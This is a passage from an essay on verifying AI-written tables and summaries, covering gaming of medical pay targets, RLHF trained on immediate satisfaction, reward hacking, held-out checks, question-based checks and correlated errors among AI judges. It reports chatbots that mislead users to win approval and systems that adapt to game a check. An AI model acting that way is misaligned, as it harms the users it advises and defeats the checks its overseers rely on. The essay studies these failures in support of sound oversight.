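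Market prices are also a noisy test of a report's accuracy. An accurate report can lead to a losing trade because of news that breaks an hour later, and a false one can lead to a profit by luck. In most cases, GPT-4o's texts led to fewer decisions to sell than the journalists' did, and a text that encourages buying will look good whenever the market is rising, even if its facts are wrong. One of the sample texts appears to date from June 2020, years before the models were trained, so their training data might have included information about what happened next.

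Huang and colleagues suggest using language models as standard investors, because the same model with fixed settings should make the same choices each time. That would make the experiment easier to repeat, but rerunning it on the same 30 days would not provide new evidence about the market.

### Average quality and individual errors

A test can compare two sources well but reveal little about any one of their mistakes. Suppose a program processes 1,000 translated sentences and would get 100 wrong even with perfect translations. One translator makes a serious error in 10% of sentences and another in 5%. When the program would otherwise have answered correctly, a serious error leads to a wrong answer half the time.

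| | Translator with 10% errors | Translator with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Program's own failures | 100 | 100 |
| Failures caused by translation | 45 | About 22 |
| Errors absorbed by the program | 45 | About 22 |
| Total failures | 145 | About 122 |

The totals correctly suggest that the second translator is better. But even with the first translator, fewer than a third of the failures come from the translation, so checking the translation behind a random failure would usually reveal no error. Moghe and colleagues' first step would remove the 100 sentences that the program cannot handle, leaving 45 failures, all caused by faulty translations. It would still miss the 45 translation errors that did not make the program fail, and it requires a clean version of every sentence. Huang and colleagues had no equivalent, because no text could guarantee that an investor would pick the right stocks.

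A classifier can sometimes flag likely labelling errors without clean data. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labelled as grammatical. When they read the sentences with that label, most did look ungrammatical. They also asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. An ordinary probe also found suspicious labels, despite being trained on the same faulty data.

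The researchers found the wrong labels by reading individual sentences where the classifier and the label disagreed. They could not have identified these labels from the total score. Smith and colleagues found a problem in their own data in a similar way. One of their best features for detecting harmful requests seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless examples contained questions.

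A review team could use a downstream test to choose between two AI systems that extract trial data. The team could run both on past reviews with verified tables and count how often each system's numbers led the approval rule to the wrong decision. If the better system caused a wrong decision in 2% of reviews, the team would have a reason to prefer it, but would still not know whether the next approval based on its numbers was correct.

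## When the producer is rewarded for the decision

A review team's count of wrong decisions is a measurement if the team uses it only to compare AI systems. The same count becomes a reward if a developer trains a system on it, or if the team pays a bonus for each table that leads to the right decision. The producer then benefits from anything that lowers the count, even changes that don't make the table more accurate.

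One assumption of the fifth premise is that decisions keep exposing errors after producers adapt to the decisions. A large test of this began in the UK in 2004, when part of family doctors' pay started to depend on whether their patients' blood pressure was below a cut-off.

### Paying for lower blood pressure

Under a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, doctors could earn up to 25% of their income by meeting targets on 136 indicators. One indicator was the share of patients with high blood pressure whose reading was 150/90 or less, where the first number is the pressure when the heart beats (systolic) and the second is the pressure between beats (diastolic). Each reading therefore counted as a yes or a no, and the practices being paid kept the records themselves.

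*Effect of pay for performance on the management and outcomes of hypertension* (Serumaga, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2011) followed 470,725 patients with high blood pressure from before the payments began until 2007. About 70% of the patients already met the target at the start. The payments had no detectable effect on that share, on how often doctors measured blood pressure, or on how intensively they treated it. They also had no detectable effect on strokes, heart attacks or deaths. Serumaga and colleagues found no improvement even though new national guidelines on high blood pressure came out within months of the first payments.

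Other studies attributed more improvement to the payments. Naci and Soumerai (2016), in *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies*, explain that many of these had too little data from before 2004. In one, the share of patients who met a cholesterol target rose from 47% in the month the scheme started to 71% two years later. Without earlier figures, nobody can tell whether the share was already rising. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* reports that the share of adults with an up-to-date blood pressure reading rose from 82.3% in 2005 to 88.3% in 2007, but the payments may not have caused that increase either.

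### Readings just below the target

Payments can also change what people write down. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China*, cite a British study that found an increased preference for blood pressure values just below the payment targets. Over ten years, far fewer British systolic readings were rounded to a number ending in zero. But the targets were associated with higher odds of an even last digit just below the cut-off, by a factor of about 1.5 for patients with diabetes and 1.65 for those with chronic kidney disease.

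This distortion probably affected only a small share of readings. If doctors had regularly written 148 for patients who measured 154, the share meeting the 150/90 target should have jumped when the payments began, and Serumaga and colleagues saw no jump. But their study covered a different target, so both findings may be right.

Recorded readings can cluster below a cut-off even when none of them is false. Suppose a patient's readings vary, and each has a 40% chance of falling below the target. If a nurse takes up to three readings and stops at the first one below the target, the chance of recording a success is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Every reading is real, but the recorded one is less informative about the patient than a single reading would be.

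Changing the measurement method can reveal how much recorded values depend on who records them. In 2012, 11 clinics in one US health system replaced manual blood pressure gauges with automated monitors. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* (Kottke, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of readings below 140/90 fell from 84.3% to 69.9%. Nurses also repeated more measurements after the change, and the fall is 5.4 percentage points when only the last reading of each visit is counted. Even with the monitors, readings of 138 remained more common than expected.

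The gap was much larger in Shanghai. Wu and colleagues compared routine records with automated readings from similar patients at the same two health centres. In the records, 90.2% of patients had blood pressure below 140/90, compared with 42.0% in the automated readings. The four most common systolic values in the records were 130, 132, 126 and 120, all well below the cut-off. Wu and colleagues suggest that doctors may have been trying to meet the city's targets. But the records also included readings that patients had taken at home and reported by phone, so the targets may not explain the whole gap.

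Neither comparison proves that the automated readings were right. Kottke and colleagues point out that they had no independent standard for judging the two methods, which is the oracle problem again.

### Leaving patients out

Producers can also improve a score by changing which cases count. The British scheme let doctors exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable, such as those who were terminally ill or had ignored three invitations to attend. This protected doctors from losing money over things they couldn't control. But if 70 of 100 patients meet a blood pressure target, excluding ten who don't raises the success rate from 70% to 78%, even though no patient's blood pressure has changed.

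*Impact of 'Stretch' Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* (Pape, Huckvale and colleagues, 2015) studied a local scheme that paid practices to meet more ambitious targets than the national scheme's. Practices met the targets significantly more often, but the increase came from excluding a higher share of patients. Some of the extra exclusions may have been justified, since a harder target is unsuitable for more patients. The success rate alone doesn't show which exclusions were justified and which only protected a doctor's income.

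Payments did seem to support some real care. When the UK scheme dropped 12 indicators in 2014, documented quality fell on all 12 within a year, with the largest fall, 62.3 percentage points, in an indicator related to health advice. The University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* interprets the smaller falls in core care, including blood pressure management, as real changes in what doctors did. It is more cautious about the large falls in recorded advice, because doctors may have kept giving the advice but stopped recording it. A real decline in core care is hard to reconcile with Serumaga and colleagues' finding that introducing payments had no effect, although removing a reward may do harm even where adding it did little good.

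### Foresight and hindsight

AI developers face a similar choice about what to reward. Many AI assistants learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare responses or whole conversations, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Evaluators usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends, when fluent text can still mislead them and nobody has acted on the advice.

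Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens if evaluators first see the result of following the advice. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. In simplified form, these are

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σ *w*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as a television having a certain feature, and *U*(*s*) is how well the user's choice turns out in that state. The probabilities *b*(*s*) are the user's beliefs after the conversation. The probabilities *w*(*s*) come from a world model, which predicts outcomes without taking the conversation into account.

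In the study's shopping task, utility depends on what the customer needs and buys. Take a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, when the cheapest one costs $1,438:

- Buying that television gives a utility of 1.
- Buying an 8K television for $1,860 gives 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.
- Buying nothing gives 0.
- Buying a television without 8K gives −1.

Now suppose a chatbot recommends a $1,010 television that lacks 8K, but leaves the customer 90% certain that it has 8K. If the television had 8K, it would be the cheapest suitable set, with a utility of 1, but its actual utility is −1. The foresight value is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, and the customer leaves happy, although the hindsight value is −1. A more persuasive chatbot could raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value.

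This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once somebody has a reason to aim for it. Liang and colleagues argue that rewarding immediate satisfaction makes a model more likely to create unrealistic expectations. A world model can also be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so distorting the facts doesn't increase the chatbot's reward.

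### Training on satisfaction

Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot advised people on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see all the features, while the user had to ask about them.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users. It talked to the chatbot, chose one of the options or none, and picked which of two chatbots had given better service. For ordinary RLHF it made this comparison right after the conversation, while for the new method it was first told how the choice had turned out, usually just whether the chosen product met the requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each setting and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

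The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. PPO trains the model on scores for new responses it keeps producing, while DPO trains it on a fixed set of comparisons. Both result columns run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | After the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | After the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
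| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, which was worse for them than buying nothing. Utility rose instead when the judgment came after the outcome, but the average of 0.18 was still far below the 1 that a customer gets from the best purchase. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3-8B in the restaurant and course settings.

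PPO training still produced a positive utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B also acted as the world model, so the outcomes did not have to come from a large model. The benefit also extended a little beyond shopping. On one set of tests for invented information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.43 after training on immediate judgements, and 0.50 after training on judgements that took the outcome into account.

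### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked one of the two chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

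| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were indistinguishable, even though the raters had already committed to a decision. The ratings differed only after buyers found out what they had bought. This suggests that learning the outcome matters more than making the decision when people check AI-written work.

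The evidence is weaker than you might expect from 200 participants, because there were only ten shopping scenarios and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. People in the same scenario with the same chatbot therefore drew on the same set of replies. A separate test of the simulated evaluator also used ten scenarios. The evaluator's preferences matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time.

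The task was also unusually easy to score. The researchers had a complete table of product features and a formula for utility, while in practice the right decision about a drug may not be known for years. The models are small and old, and a more capable one might learn to exploit weaknesses in the simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues note that long, multi-stage decisions would need a more elaborate simulation.

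In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, which had been trained on judgements made after the outcome, said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and would have found that it met the requirement. The study's formula gives a utility of 770 / 950, or 0.81, but the customer had no way to learn about the missed saving. A reward based on whether the purchase was suitable did little to discourage false claims about the alternatives.

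### Who controls the outcome

The shopping experiment and the blood pressure payments differ in who controls the result, which could explain why their findings seem to conflict. A chatbot could claim that a television had 8K resolution, but the claim could not change the television. A medical practice took the readings, recorded them, and decided which patients to exclude, so it could influence the number that determined its pay.

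An AI system that fills in the drug table is in much the same position as the practice if its reward depends on the approval rule's decision. Rewarding approvals would be a poor idea because the rule uses only the numbers the system supplies. Rewarding decisions that match those from independently checked tables would be closer to the shopping experiment, and could work better than rewarding tables that look right to a reader. But the system would still have no incentive to correct errors that don't change the decision, which include most isolated errors in a table of 200 trials.

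AI models sometimes earn high rewards in training without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Liang and colleagues cite recent evidence of it in language models. A higher score after training can therefore mean that the model does the task better, or only that it has become better at earning the reward.

As an invented example, suppose half of an AI system's tables contain serious errors, and a check passes 95% of the sound tables and 30% of the faulty ones. After the system is trained on the check, the overall pass rate rises from 62.5% to 92.5%. Either of the following could explain the rise.

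| | Before training | The tables improved | The system adapted to the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables with serious errors | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| Faulty tables that pass | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| All tables that pass | 62.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Passing tables that are faulty | 24% | 1% | 49% |

In the last column, a table that passes the check is about as likely to be faulty as any other. Real training could produce a mixture of the two, and the pass rate alone would not show the proportions.

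### Keeping one check out of the reward

A held-out check, whose results never train or reward the producer, can help distinguish the two explanations. Utility was such a check in Liang and colleagues' experiments, because they measured it but did not train the models on it. Someone who looked only at satisfaction would have concluded that ordinary RLHF was working very well.

A held-out check is useful only if it can fail when the rewarded check passes. If the reward depends on the approval rule's answer, running the same rule on other trials might again miss errors that don't change its answer. Comparing a sample of the counts with the original trial reports would be more informative, because it could find a wrong count even when the decision was right.

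The main drawback of a held-out check is losing useful training material. A developer who finds 50 wrong counts through the check will want to train the system on them, but that would turn the check into another reward. People can still correct the counts in the table, and they can look for the cause and fix it, provided they then test the new system on cases they have not used before.

Independent measurement takes resources too. The automated readings in Shanghai required equipment, a dedicated area, two or three measurements per patient, and staff to help. The producer may also have a reason to avoid the check. Kottke and colleagues warn that payment schemes could discourage clinics from adopting automated monitors, since higher readings would make their results look worse. They suggest such schemes may have to require the monitors.

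A held-out check loses some of its value when a team uses it to choose between systems, even if nobody trains on the results. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an AI system on the same 100 reviews, and every version would pass 80% of reviews in the long run. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically pass about 87. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the team will overstate the system's quality by about seven percentage points. To find out how good the chosen version is, the team needs to test it on reviews that weren't used to choose it.

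## Setting up decisions on purpose as a check on AI work

Keeping a check out of training prevents the AI from learning to game it, but the check still finds only errors that affect the answers to its questions. Researchers who evaluate AI-written summaries and translations have worked for years on how to choose such questions. They usually answer the same questions from the source and from the AI's text, then flag the answers that differ.

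### Asking the source and the summary

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced an early tool of this kind, called QAGS. It works in three steps:

1. One model writes 20 questions about a summary.
2. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the original article.
3. A program measures how many words the two answers share, and averages the results.

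One question about a rugby report was who had scored their first try of the season. The answer from the article was Joel Moon, but the answer from the summary was Kevin Sinfield, so the summary had the wrong player.

On one set of news summaries, QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's judgements of accuracy, compared with 0.30 for the best older measure. On a set of one-sentence summaries, the figures were only 0.17 and 0.13. Asking more questions raised the correlation on the first set from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20, but using 50 raised it only to 0.58.

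Wang and colleagues also checked 400 questions by hand and found that many differing answers did not come from errors in the summary. The answering model got 32.5% of the questions wrong when it worked from the article. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but worded differently. For example, the two answers to a question about where archaeologists had found some mummified birds were "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt". Language models now read far better than they did in 2020, but differences in wording remain a problem for any tool that compares words.

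QAGS generates its questions from the summary, so it cannot expose an omission. If a summary never mentions side effects, no question will cover them. AskQE generates its questions from the source instead. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) designed it for people who need to check a translation but cannot read its language. A model writes questions about the English original, then answers them twice, once from the original and once from a machine translation of the translated text back into English.

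Researchers tested AskQE on biomedical translations in which professionals had marked the errors. The right decision was to reject a translation with a major or critical error and accept any other. AskQE made the right decision 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the next best measure.

A simpler version, which rejected a translation when too many answers differed, was 42% accurate at the strictest limit and 74% accurate at the loosest limit of five differing answers. But the tool asked an average of only 3.4 questions per passage, so the loosest limit must have accepted nearly every translation. The 74% probably reflects how many of the translations were acceptable, and AskQE's best result is barely higher. Differences in wording again caused trouble, as only 43% of the paired answers matched exactly among translations with no significant errors, compared with 38% among translations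 with critical errors.

Questions with a yes-or-no answer avoid most of this trouble. In *Cross-Examination Framework*, Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026) had a model write such questions from both the source and the AI's text, wording each one so that the correct answer according to that text was "yes". The model then answered each question from the other text with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A "no" suggests a contradiction. An "I don't know" suggests that the AI left something out if the question came from the source, or made something up if the question came from the AI's text.

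The differing answers matched 298 of 449 errors (66%) that people had marked in news summaries. The rate was 92% for errors about how people or things relate to each other and 86% for wrong names and other entities, but only 34% for unclear references, such as a pronoun that could mean two people. In English-to-Japanese translations, the differing answers matched 78% of 852 errors that changed the meaning, but the model that ran this check also decided which answers matched a marked error, which may have inflated the result. None of these rates account for false alarms.

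### Proof checkers

Mathematicians have a much stricter version of this kind of check. With a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows from the rules. If one step is missing, Lean does not accept the proof, however convincing it looks to a reader.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem says what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. It will accept a proof that subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result. Someone who meant ordinary subtraction would then have a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

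Most AI-written work has no equivalent of Lean's rules. No program can derive the number of headaches in a trial from first principles, so somebody or something has to read the report to check it.

Language models can also judge proofs written in ordinary prose, though with less certainty. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that the strictest single prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", detected 108 of 140 errors. With the same set of varied prompts, one small model detected 137 and another only 90. The test data did not mark where each error was, so a model could get credit for rejecting a faulty proof for the wrong reason.

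### A procedure for the table of trials

The same approach could work for an AI-written table of 500 clinical trials, with one trial per row. The steps would be as follows:

1. Choose the questions before looking at the table. One might be "Did a smaller share of the drug group than of the comparison group have a heart attack?" Anyone who reads the table first may only think of questions about what is in it.
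2. Answer each question twice. A person or an AI model answers from the trial report without seeing the table, and a program answers from the row without seeing the report.
3. Ask many small questions, and use several cut-offs for each number, since a single cut-off misses most small errors. Include some questions whose right answer is "no".
4. Plant known errors in a copy of the table, which is called error seeding, and keep a list of them.
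5. Send every disagreement to a person who has the trial report, without revealing which errors are planted.
6. Keep some of the questions out of the AI system's training, so that they remain a held-out check.

A team checking AI summaries can take some of its questions from *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), such as whether a summary presents speculation as fact or describes a planned action as already done. These questions apply to almost any document, so the team can choose them before the AI writes anything.

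The question in step 2 does not need a yes-or-no answer. Someone with the report open could copy the number of heart attacks, and a program could compare it with the table. That would expose any difference, including differences that fall between two cut-offs. Yes-or-no questions are more useful for prose, where two correct answers may have no words in common.

What the person sees in step 5 matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check a table of facts that an AI system had extracted from three science news articles. The researchers had put errors in about 30% of the entries. Some participants saw the full article, some saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the entry, and others saw an AI-written explanation of the entry.

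The paragraphs made checking faster, and people judged the entries about as accurately as with the full article. The explanations also saved time, but people who had them noticed fewer errors. The prompt had told the AI to justify each entry, even the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. For complicated entries, the full article may be the best option.

### Estimating the errors that remain

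Suppose a review team plants 20 errors in its copy of the 500 rows and runs the check, with these results (all invented):

| Type of alarm | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | 8 |
| Real errors | 6 |
| False alarms | 12 |
| Total | 26 |

The check found 8 of the 20 planted errors, or 40%. If it also found 40% of the real errors, the 6 it found imply a total of

6 × 20 / 8 = 15.

About nine real errors therefore remain in the table. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by releasing marked fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

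With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. A check that finds 8 of them could have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%, which would put the number of real errors between 9 and 31. That range doesn't account for the luck involved in finding six real errors. If the team planted 100 errors and the check found 40, the range would narrow to about 12 to 20 real errors, but someone would have to look at 32 more alarms.

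The estimate also assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. If the team types random numbers into the table, many of the planted errors will be absurdly large or small, and the check will find them more easily than a count mistakenly taken from the neighbouring column. The team would then underestimate the number of real errors. It would do better to imitate mistakes the AI system has made before, in roughly the same proportions. It should also include some types of error that it had not thought of when writing the questions.

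### Twenty-six rows or 500

If checking a row against its trial report takes five minutes, the two options compare as follows:

| | Check the alarms | Check every row |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 26 | 500 |
| Reading time | 2 hours 10 minutes | 41 hours 40 minutes |
| Real errors found | 6 | Up to 15 |
| Reading time per real error | 22 minutes | At least 2 hours 47 minutes |

The alarms direct the reader to rows that are much more likely to be wrong. If she checked 26 rows at random, she would find fewer than one real error on average. Checking every row could find more than twice as many errors as following the alarms, but she might not find all 15, because she may get tired or misread a report herself.

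Whether finding the remaining nine errors justifies another 39 hours depends on what the table is for. Nine errors that point in different directions would barely change a risk ratio pooled from 500 trials. But if another team looks up the result of one trial, an error in that row could mislead them.

The table leaves out the time the team spends choosing questions and planting errors. More importantly, its figures apply only if an AI model answers the questions by reading the 500 reports. A person would have to open every report anyway and might as well check the row too. The saving therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model can answer the questions.

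### Questions nobody asks, and too many alarms

If all the questions are about heart attacks, an error in the drug's dose will go unnoticed. Adding questions helps, but nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. A team can also check every entry in some randomly chosen rows, whether or not those rows were flagged. Checking 25 rows would take about two hours. If a type of error affects 10% of rows, the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one example. For a type that affects 1% of rows, the chance is only 22%, so both methods will often miss rare errors.

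Taking questions from the source creates the opposite problem for summaries, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. In Raha and colleagues' tests, the news summaries did not answer 41% to 58% of the questions taken from the articles. Most of these omissions were presumably harmless. Someone who knows the summary's purpose has to decide which facts it must include, which is another reason to choose the questions first.

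False alarms also build up quickly as the number of questions grows. Suppose the AI model gives a wrong answer to 1% of the questions it answers from the reports, and that its mistakes are unrelated. Ignoring real errors, the number of rows with false alarms would be:

| Questions per row | Rows with a false alarm | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 48 | 4 hours |
| 50 | 197 | 16 hours 25 minutes |

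With ten questions per row, the model could get at most about one question in 400 wrong and still produce only 12 false alarms, as few as in the example above.

One remedy is to flag a row only if at least two answers differ. With ten questions per row, this would cut false alarms from 48 to about two. But it would also miss any real error that changes only one answer, as small errors often do. A better option may be to ask a second model whenever an answer differs, and call in a person only if the second model also disagrees with the table. How much that helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

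### Models that make the same mistakes

Like any second source, a second model won't expose an error if it misreads the report in the same way as the AI system that filled in the table. Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to match more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

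In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. They asked models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

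Using the same model to produce the table and to check it is especially risky. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. After adjusting for how lenient each model was, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. This happened even though the models judged the answers in a fresh session and were not told who had written them.

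Taking the checker from a different company may help less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both accept is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. Using two models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one of their tests. The table shows how that reduction would affect two checkers with the same error rate.

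| False claims each checker accepts | Both accept, no correlation | Both accept, correlation 0.26 | Both accept, correlation 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Halving the error rate helps much more than switching to a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues' measurements also suggest that switching families helps little. The share of false claims that both checkers accepted was 9.8% when the checkers came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method, the share was slightly higher across families. Both methods used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, so the results may differ for written answers.

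Adding many more checkers also has limited value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Because their mistakes overlapped, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Some of the answers counted as mistakes may be matters of opinion, because people also disagree about many of the sentences.

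Other panels show similar overlap, although voting helps in some tasks and not in others:

- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shopping, and found that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any single judge.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
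- *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were unanimous and wrong on only 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and on none of 530 mathematics questions. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram.

Some models' mistakes overlap much less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested three leading models on judging whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, the sets of mistakes overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for programming. Some models applied the requirements more strictly than others, which may explain why they made different mistakes. A confusing table in a trial report seems more likely to mislead several models in the same way.

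Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested combinations of reviewers on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones. The evidence is also weak, because Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output.

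### Opposite questions and shared mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to expose some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and have models judge both. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have made a shared mistake.

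Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the contradiction exposes six shared mistakes. The method misses the other four because at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared mistakes in written answers.

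Asking opposite questions works well for a model that says yes too readily, but poorly for one that misreads a report. In the headache trial, the questions might be "Did fewer than 30 people in the caffeine group have a headache?" and "Did 30 or more people in the caffeine group have a headache?" A model that reads 51 from the wrong column will answer no to the first and yes to the second. Both answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other and with the faulty table.

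Shared mistakes also distort the estimate from planted errors. The checker may repeat the AI system's real mistakes, but nothing in the trial report leads it to repeat a planted one. Suppose the checker shares half of the system's real mistakes and finds 40% of the rest. It finds only 20% of all real errors, so the six it found would be out of about 30, twice the original estimate. The randomly chosen rows help guard against this, provided a person checks them against the reports without seeing the AI's answers.

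### Questions compared with ordinary reading

One experiment comes close to comparing this kind of check with ordinary reading. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed results from 72 of them. Each person saw 20 English passages about COVID-19 with Spanish translations. Half of the translations were good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and the other half needed a bilingual person's review first.

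Participants first decided whether to share each Spanish translation after seeing only the translation and the English original. They then decided again with one of four kinds of help. One group saw a table of questions, with answers from the English text and from a back-translation (a machine translation of the Spanish back into English). A second group saw only the back-translation. A third saw highlights on possible errors in the Spanish text, and a fourth saw an AI-written assessment of the translation.

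| Help | Faulty translations held back | Good translations shared |
|---|---|---|
| None (all groups) | 50.9% | 73.3% |
| Error highlights | 54.6% | 75.3% |
| AI assessment | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Back-translation | 62.2% | 80.5% |
| Question table | 68.7% | 84.8% |

The question table had the best results in both columns. The people who used it had held back about 54% of the faulty translations on their own, so their improvement was slightly smaller than these results suggest. Having a second chance to decide probably explains little of the improvement, since the group with error highlights also decided twice and did not improve significantly.

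Everyone had to commit to a decision both times, so having to commit cannot explain the improvement. It is also unclear whether the questions explain it. Overall, people with the question table made the right decision 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for those with only the back-translation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may have come from having a second English text to compare with the first.

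The participants could barely read the Spanish, so the first round was a weak test of reading. A bilingual reader might have done better than any of these groups. The errors were also artificial, because a language model had inserted them into human translations. Even with the question table, participants wrongly judged nearly a third of the faulty translations safe to share.

No published experiment seems to have compared the full procedure with ordinary reading on the same AI-written tables or summaries. A fair comparison would use tables containing real AI errors that experts had already found by checking every entry against its source. Two groups would each spend two hours reading, one on whichever rows they chose and the other on rows the check had flagged. A third group would get rows chosen at random, to show how much of any advantage comes from knowing where to look.
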